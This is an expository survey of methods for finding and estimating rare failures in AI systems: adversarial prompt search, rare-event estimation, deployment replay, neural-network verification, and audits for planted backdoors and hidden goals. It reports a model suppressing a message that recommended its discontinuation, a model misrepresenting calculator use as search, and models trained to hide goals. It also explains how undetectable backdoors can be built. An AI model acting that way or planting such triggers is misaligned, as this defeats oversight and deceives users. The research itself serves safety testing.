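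The table compares sources of passages against Llama 3.1 8B. The perplexities are geometric means.

| Source of the passages | Perplexity | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the target | 21 | 2.6% |
| Copy trained on prompts known to cause toxic text | 34 | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 72 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, which trains only on successful attacks | 83 | 5.7% |

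ASTPrompter caused unsafe text 15 times as often as ordinary sampling, with passages that were less than twice as unlikely per token. This difference multiplies with each token, so at these averages a particular 20-token passage from ASTPrompter is about 160,000 times less likely than one from ordinary sampling.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of realism. The human-written passages scored as much less likely than the untrained model's, so the measure partly reflects how much a text resembles the model's own writing. Hu and colleagues measure perplexity with a model trained on real users' prompts, though the result still depends on which users wrote them.

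The 39% may include judge errors, because Llama Guard 3 provided both the training reward and the test results. Hardy and colleagues also built searchers from four models and ran each searcher against all four. The Mistral 7B searcher had average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 across the targets, while the TinyLlama searcher scored between 0.06 and 0.07. The targets may share a weakness that only the Mistral searcher found. But the judge's input includes the searcher's passage as well as the continuation, so an unsafe passage could raise the score even if the continuation is safe.

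Making a search favour realistic inputs usually lowers its success rate. When Hardy and colleagues increased the weight on likely text, the passages became more natural but caused fewer unsafe continuations. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained their searcher to favour realistic prompts. Its realism score rose from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would match real users' prompts, and its success rate fell from 56% to 51%.

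But unreadable attacks are not always stronger. Hu and colleagues report that their readable prompts, with up to 30 tries per request, succeeded on 99.5% of harmful requests to GPT-4o. They report 12.5% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an unreadable attack.

One argument for restricting a search to realistic inputs is that developers have limited time, and an implausible input may never occur by chance. Hardy and colleagues add that likely text is harder to filter out and more useful as an example in safety training. Another reason to prefer realistic scenarios is that some models behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

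The case against requiring realistic inputs is that an attacker can supply an input that would never arise by chance. An odd input may also reveal a flaw that matters elsewhere, as ring-shaped groups of stones did when they exposed a fault in how KataGo judges whether stones are safe. How much realism to require therefore depends on who supplies the inputs. A pose that a warehouse robot could never reach matters little if nobody is trying to topple the robot, but gibberish that makes a public chatbot fail is a more serious concern because anyone can type it.

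### When the policy is not at fault

Some situations, such as another car swerving into the target's lane at the last moment, defeat every policy and so reveal no mistake by the target. One way to express this is to compare the target's failure probability F(x) with F*(x), the lowest that any policy with the same information could achieve on the same input. The part of the failure that is the policy's fault is

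F(x) − F*(x).

Nobody knows F*(x) for a complicated task, but any other policy's failure rate on x is an upper limit on it. If the target falls 90% of the time from a given pose and another controller for the same robot falls 20% of the time, at least 70 percentage points of the target's failure rate are avoidable. If the second controller always falls too, the comparison doesn't show whether the falls are avoidable, because a third controller might stay up.

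Whether an exploit shows a weakness depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, any exploit shows a weakness because nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Gleave and colleagues chose such games for their robots because in collaborative games like driving, "even the optimal policy may be exploitable".

Suppose two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, and neither can stop once it has started. If one goes and the other waits, the first gains 2 points and the second gains 1. If both wait, they gain nothing, and if both go, each loses 10. When one driver goes and the other waits, neither can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the target goes, a searcher rewarded only for the target's losses will go too. The target then loses 10 points, though its policy is optimal against any driver who waits.

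Exploitation can still reveal a fault in the target when the game is not zero-sum. In the bargaining games described earlier, the target made a mistake whenever it accepted a deal that left it with a loss, because it could have refused.

A chatbot can nearly always decline a request, so few prompts force it to say something harmful. More often, the problem is that the test counts acceptable answers as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable. A model that answers those last two has not failed.

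### Tests for a genuine failure

The most direct way to test whether a policy is at fault is to see whether a better policy, or a person, succeeds on the same input. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, for example, a blinded runner beat the opponent that made the ordinary runner fall. Researchers using adaptive stress testing apply the same idea when they compare two collision-avoidance systems on the same simulated flights. For a chatbot, a person can read the prompt and say what an acceptable answer would be, which also helps catch the judge's errors.

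A genuine failure should also recur at a measurable rate when the tester runs the target on the same input again. The new runs have to be separate from those used to select the input, because a search picks out lucky results. Suppose 10,000 prompts each make the target fail 5% of the time, and the tester samples five replies to each. By chance, about a dozen prompts will produce at least three failures and so appear to make the target fail most of the time. Fresh replies would show that their real failure rate is 5%.

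Hu and colleagues count a prompt as successful only if Llama Guard 3 flags all five sampled replies. A prompt that makes the target fail half the time would pass this test only about 3% of the time. The rule is sensible for finding reliable attacks, but it would discard many real, intermittent failures.

But recurrence is a poor check on the judge, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. When people reviewed 140 prompts that had passed the five-reply rule, they found at least one harmful reply for 118 of them. For the other 22, about one in six, all five flags were wrong. If each flag independently had a one in three chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong for only one prompt in 243.

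A tester can check how broad a failure is by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, or by changing a detail of a maze that should not affect the route. If the target still fails, the cause is probably more general than that exact input. The tester can also change only the suspected cause and see whether the failure disappears, as it largely did when researchers broke the ring of stones in KataGo's positions.

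*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, asks for similar evidence when researchers report that a model has exploited a flaw in its scoring. A report should give the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole. Reports of inputs found by search could follow the same standard. On the last point, a change of settings closed the loophole behind KataGo's early passing, but its weakness to the cyclic attack persisted.

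A failure that disappears when the input is reworded can still be real. An attacker who knows the exact words can reuse them, and one who doesn't can try thousands of small variations, as Best-of-N does.

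## How likely is a failure that random testing never shows?

A searcher finds failures quickly by leaving the reference distribution, so the input it returns doesn't show how often the target fails. Suppose a search finds a prompt that always makes a chatbot give a dangerous reply. The search would return the same prompt whether a thousand people a day typed something similar or nobody ever did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimisation can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. It can also miss behaviour that does occur, if it gets stuck or searches the wrong kind of input.

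To get a probability, a tester has to state a reference distribution P and estimate p, the average of F(x) over it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that chance can enter p through the draw of the prompt or the sampling of the reply. One target might fail every time on one prompt in a million, while another fails once in a million replies to any prompt. Both have a p of one in a million, but a search over prompts can expose only the first target, because every prompt is equally likely to make the second one fail. Most estimation methods deal with one kind of chance at a time.

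### A benchmark of very rare events

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied chance in the inputs, on a problem small enough to check. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model takes a short random text and outputs the token it scores highest, so the same text always gives the same output. A "failure" means that the model outputs one particular token. The texts come from eight reference distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, and English and Spanish words. In all of them, each token is random and independent of the others, so the probability of any text is easy to compute.

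The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random texts to learn the true frequency of each token. For each model and distribution, they then picked up to 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs. With that budget, random testing has slightly less than a 50% chance of seeing the most common of these tokens at least once. For a one-in-a-billion token, the chance is about 1 in 15,000.

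Two of their four methods search for texts that produce the token, then correct for the search by importance sampling, as in the humanoid tests. One keeps the tokens independent but changes the odds at each position. If P_i(b) is the original probability of token b at position i, the new probability is proportional to

P_i(b) · e^(g_i(b)/T).

Here g_i(b) is an average gradient, which estimates how much putting b at position i raises the score of the wanted output, and T is a temperature. The averages and the sampled texts depend on each other, so the method updates them in turn over 256 batches. The other search method, the gradient-guided walk described earlier, replaces one token at a time and can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together.

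The remaining two methods extrapolate from activations and don't need to find a failing text. The simpler one subtracts the highest token score from the wanted token's score on each random text, fits a bell curve to these differences, and calculates how much of the curve lies above zero.

The more ambitious method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's activations just before the output. It splits each record into two parts, *a*, which lies along a direction that matters for the wanted token, and *b*, which is everything else. It then combines every *a* with every *b*, turning 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic records that would produce the token. Sorting the *a* parts first allows these to be counted without checking every pair.

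The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. Suppose a and b are independent and normally distributed, and the token has a probability of one in 100 million. If the token appears when a + b is large enough, the method needs roughly 10,000 records. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about 28,000. If only a matters, it needs 100 million, the same as random testing.

Wu and Hilton score each estimate by its loss,

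r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. One that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
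| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search with independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by replacing tokens in turn | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Search did better than extrapolation on all three models. With many more records, the recombination method's loss fell but levelled off above the losses of the search methods. More records would have fixed an uneven split between a and b, so the remaining error must come from treating the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. The search with independent tokens got worse as the models grew, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

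Any red-teaming method can estimate the probability of failure in this way if someone can compute how much more likely the search made each input, but the estimate is only as good as the search. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it might work on failures that no search could find, which the next section discusses. They also acknowledge that the failures they study are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out.

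### When the search finds nothing

If a search-based estimator finds no text that produces the token, its estimate is zero and the loss above becomes infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not have those true probabilities in practice. On the same benchmark, they find that the search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens.

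Their alternative is an old engineering idea that reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones. Versions of it are called subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting. It needs a graded failure score. The tester runs 1,000 inputs from the reference distribution and sets a threshold that the top 100 pass. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 more inputs, rejecting any change that puts an input's score below the threshold. The tester also rejects some changes that lead to less likely inputs, so that the new set represents the part of the reference distribution above the threshold. The tester then sets a higher threshold that the top 100 of the new set pass, and repeats the process.

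Suppose this happens five times, with 10% of the inputs passing each threshold, and 30% of the final set are failures. The probability of failure is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. The whole procedure takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs, whereas random testing would need about a million for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If all the inputs were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 22%. The real error is larger, because each set descends from only 100 inputs of the set before.

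The method can also go wrong if high scores do not lead towards failure. The inputs around a failure may all look safe, and the thresholds will then direct the search elsewhere.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations instead of text, because activations, unlike tokens, can change by arbitrarily small amounts. They fit a distribution to the activations that random texts produce, then raise the threshold on the target token's lead over its closest rival until the lead reaches zero. During tuning, bell curves gave five times the median loss of a distribution with heavier tails. Even a good fit doesn't settle how likely the failure is on real text, because there may be no text that produces the extreme activations that splitting reaches.

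The best method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised. When the loss penalises underestimates and overestimates by the same factor equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the loss penalises underestimates much more, as Wu and Hilton's does, recombination beat splitting because recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the method that overestimates might be preferable in an audit for catastrophic failures. That is reasonable if the bias is always in the same direction, but their evidence comes only from these small models.

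The benchmark is also less reliable for the rarest events. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion texts, so its "true" frequency has a standard error of about 48%.

### Subset simulation on twelve language models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to whole prompts and need only the target's replies. Their method, RARETRAP, needs a reference distribution over prompts that also allows small changes to a prompt. It draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of another language model, the surrogate. It then replaces each point with the nearest token, and the 40 tokens form the prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers changes some of the tokens and leaves the rest the same. The formula does not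 ensure that the tokens form a sentence.

The researchers looked for two failures that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. They tested ten open-weight models for both failures, but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for long replies. If at least 20 of the first 200 random prompts caused the failure, they reported that rate directly. Otherwise, they used subset simulation with 1,000 prompts per set.

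For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set passed 20,000. The estimated probability of passing 20,000 tokens is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 runs. For GPT-5.4, at a still higher effort setting, the probability was 1.3%. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude.

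With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, all ten open-weight models received the same distribution of prompts. The models' probabilities of an overlong reply ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The table shows the results when the target was its own surrogate.

| Target | Target as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
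| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron, changing the surrogate changed the estimated probability of the same failure almost sixtyfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn readers to treat the results as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They checked four of their estimates against plain random sampling and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

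### Chance in the target's replies

A test that takes one reply per prompt can miss a failure even when the prompt is one that can trigger it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always produced its most likely next token. But when the researchers sampled 10,000 of its replies to each request, a judge flagged at least one reply as harmful for 74% of the requests.

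False alarms add up over so many replies, but they probably explain only a small part of Llama's 74%, because the same judge flagged at least one reply for only 18% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes too much computing power for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately less safe version of the target and use importance sampling to correct the result. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

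They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds when people ask the same thing in their own words.

Yang and colleagues train the less safe version specifically for the event they want to measure. They checked their estimates on two fairly small models, using events as rare as one in a billion whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million in the smaller model, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16. That is imprecise for a common event, but enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million one. Training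 the less safe version takes computing power beyond that used for the 128 samples.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. At intervals, it shifts sampling towards partial replies that, based on the model's internal activations, look likely to end in the failure. This is close to splitting, with partial replies in place of inputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such work on language models as "still in its infancy".

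### Forecasting from a few hundred prompts

Methods for a fixed prompt don't estimate how bad the worst prompt will be once millions of people use the model. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a much smaller test. They call the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, which is the same as F(x). A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no failure, but each prompt still has an elicitation probability, and the largest of these show how quickly the risk grows with the number of prompts.

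Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the worst that a tester should expect among n prompts. Statisticians know that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution for a transformed version of the elicitation probability. Under this assumption,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

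where C and k are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it.

Suppose −ln Q(n) is 16 at 100 prompts and 8 at 1,000. It then halves with every tenfold increase in n.

| Prompts | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
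| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure here. But among 100,000 prompts, one would probably cause the failure about once in seven tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous technical information, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 subjects. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size for these requests, it was that close in 72% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

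The risk from many moderately safe prompts can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one failure is above 99%. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was very dangerous.

Such forecasts can also guide a search. The researchers used small samples to predict whether, on a fixed budget, a more capable model would find a worse prompt than a less capable model that could write more prompts. The predictions were right 63% of the time, or 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always picking the more common answer would have been right 54% of the time.

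The forecasts rest on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. To save computing power, most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be far lower than the probability of a harmful reply of any kind. Angell and colleagues propose replacing this measure with their own estimates.

The most restrictive assumption is that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This is plausible for ordinary users over a short period, but an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal violates it, as does any searcher that learns from its results.

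### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use has a more realistic reference distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a judge checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. The researchers later ran the same judge on real traffic to check the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

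According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

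The study also tested whether inputs chosen for causing failures can predict real rates. OpenAI's usual safety tests include real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times between releases, those prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while the replayed conversations predicted it 92% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming that no rate had changed since the previous model, because many had barely changed.

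People outside a company usually cannot see its traffic. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The estimates are still accurate enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones.

Replay is a form of random testing, so it also tends to miss rare events. OpenAI puts the lowest rate that replay can detect at about one case in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

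Williams and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, as Uesato and colleagues did with the humanoid's starting poses. Even with this method, old conversations would show little about how a new model uses tools that its predecessor never had.

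## Can a search find every way in which a policy fails?

One failing run proves that a policy can fail, but a search that finds no failures proves much less, because it may have missed some. Its value as evidence depends on the search's power, the probability that it would find a given kind of failure if the policy had one.

Suppose a tester believes, before searching, that the policy has this kind of failure with probability q. If the search has power w, never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability falls to

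q(1 − w) / (1 − qw).

If a policy has a 50% probability of having a failure, a search with a 90% chance of detecting that failure lowers the probability to 9% when it finds nothing. A search with a 20% chance of detecting it lowers the probability only to 44%.

Testers seldom know how likely their search is to find the failures that exist. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe an example from the UK AI Security Institute. They built scenarios in which a language model could act against people's wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The first versions typically produced no such behaviour. The researchers then altered the scenarios until some appeared, so the earlier clean results had reflected the scenarios more than the models.

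### Failures that no feasible search can reach

For some policies, every practical search has a power close to zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits. Computing the hash takes almost no time, but finding a text with a particular hash is computationally infeasible.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply only when the hash of its prompt equals one fixed value. If the hash behaves like a random number, a random prompt triggers the failure with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and no search will find a failing prompt. A graded score doesn't help, because a prompt whose hash is wrong by one bit is no closer to a failing prompt than any other. A tester who can read the chatbot's code could still find and delete the check without learning which prompt triggers it.

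A failure this rare could still do harm, because the figure applies only to prompts written without knowledge of the trigger. Whoever built the chatbot could have chosen a phrase and stored its hash, and could then cause the failure at will by entering that phrase.

Failures like this one are the reason for Wu and Hilton's interest in extrapolating from activations, which doesn't require a failing input.

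In a neural network, the check can be hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, hidden mechanisms that change a model's output when the input carries a secret trigger. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

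Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A tester with black-box access cannot find even one input on which it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some working triggers doesn't help the tester make new ones.

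The second construction also defeats some white-box testers. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even a tester who has the weights, the data and those random numbers has no efficient way to distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

Both results assume that the tester has limited computing time and that certain problems in cryptography or statistics are as hard as experts believe. The white-box proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, both built on random features. They don't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

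Within those limits, the results also restrict what anyone can certify. Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone could plant undetectable backdoors in them. Every input to an altered classifier would then have an adversarial example close by. An efficient certifier that never approved a fragile classifier would have to reject the altered classifiers. Since it could not distinguish them from the unaltered ones, it would reject nearly all of the unaltered ones too.

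### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification does not depend on whether a search is strong enough to find a failure, because a proof covers every input in a set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifiers usually look for a counterexample to a property. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

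Many verifiers do this by calculating limits on each layer's output. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the network outputs their sum. The output is therefore 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes that each value in the first layer lies between −2 and 2. It then treats these values as unrelated, which gives an output range of −4 to 4. The method therefore cannot prove that the output never exceeds 3, although this is true. A more careful method called CROWN tracks how each value depends on the original inputs, and here it finds the exact limits.

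Both methods certify only true statements, though they may fail to certify some of them. A complete verifier settles every case by splitting the problem into smaller ones and calculating new limits for each, but this can take exponential time.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, x). The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for the conditions that hold and 0 for the others. The network computes

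y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The y values of n clauses add up to n only if every clause holds. So asking whether any input can make the network output n amounts to asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can answer all such questions in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

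Anyone can check a proposed failing input by running the network once. Nobody knows of an equally short way to prove that a network has no failing input, at least not one that works for every such network.

The theorem is about the worst case among all ReLU networks with linear limits on their inputs and outputs, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, from a prototype of the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X. Each unit is either active or inactive, so a naive method might have to consider 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Their method could ignore many of the units, and they used it to prove several useful properties, such as that the networks never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

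This guarantee covers only the system's advice. The near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found with adaptive stress testing developed over many seconds and depended on the pilots' delays and manoeuvres as well as the system's instructions. Some verifiers now analyse a small neural controller together with equations for the machine it steers, which comes closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

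*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 current tools. The test problems included image classifiers as well as the aircraft networks. A typical task is to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples only near that image, so each further image needs its own proof. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

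Even a correct proof may not match the running program, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while computers round them. An input whose output is very close to the limit can count as a failure on one machine and a success on another. For this reason, if a counterexample broke the output limit only when the organisers allowed an error of up to 0.0001, the 2026 rules gave full points to the tool that found it but did not count it as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof.

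Network size is another obstacle to verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its main weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but memory use peaked at about 27 gigabytes during the calculation. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed. For deeper networks, the same technique made the limits much looser, and so less useful for proofs.

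For a chatbot, even stating the property to be proved is difficult, because "the reply is never harmful" is not a limit on a few numbers. Wu and Hilton point out that using a second model as a judge can make such a property exact. For instance, one could define code as buggy if GPT-4 ends its answer with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs. A proof would then have to cover both models, and it would establish only that the judge never flags a reply. This is weaker than proving that no reply is harmful, because judges are often wrong about the replies that searches find.

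### Are natural failures easier to find than planted ones?

The hardness results apply to worst cases and deliberate sabotage. Ordinary failures are not designed to resist a search, so they may be much easier to find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some support for this view. Kaneko considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only by adding training examples labelled according to a secret rule. The attack works only if the model learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

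Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem. The argument doesn't cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because they enter through the random numbers or the weights.

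Ordinary training also works from examples, so it is unlikely to produce anything like the hash check. But Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, while a searcher starts with none, so even a simple failure can be practically impossible to find. For instance, a secret phrase of eight tokens would be easy to learn from examples. With the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, there are about 3 × 10³⁷ such phrases, so a searcher without useful hints would never guess the right one.

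Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* whether a defender could instead recognise a trigger when it arrives. In their game, the attacker first chooses a function, then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker changes the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it has been given.

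The defender can win efficiently if the functions belong to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For general circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses an attack based on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it works. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. Researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer networks that nobody tried to disguise.

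One of their examples is a logical formula that gives the same output as a much simpler formula on every input except one. With 100 yes-or-no variables, that is one input in 2¹⁰⁰. On random inputs, every step in the calculation receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so the obvious defence of monitoring each step for unusual combinations would not detect the exception.

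Developers have access to the whole training process, including the data, an advantage that this game leaves out. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this access may be enough to detect a trigger even in an obscure network, but nobody has proved it.

### Tests with planted behaviours

Researchers can also measure the power of a search by experiment. One team plants a known behaviour in a model, and another team or an AI agent tries to find it without being told what it is.

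In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had an AI investigator look for a hidden goal in a model that had learned to keep the goal secret. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help to read a network's internal activations. It found the goal in 13% of investigations, and often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

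If single investigations succeeded independently, four of them would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so the pooled result is rather low for many runs. Either the investigators tended to miss the goal together, or the pooling agent sometimes discarded the right answer.

Success required searching the training data and reading activations, which outside testers often cannot do. The researchers also developed the investigator on the same target model, so the result may not carry over to other models. Three out of four human teams had found the hidden goal in the same task.

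A different Anthropic agent looked for concerning behaviour of any kind by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. It elicited seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many other suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) is a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each of 14 behaviours was planted in four versions. Half the versions learned their behaviour from conversations that showed it, and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

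The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools had a second model write many varied prompts for the target and returned all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target continues raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Target continues a reply begun for it, with openings from a second model | 51.6% |
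| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

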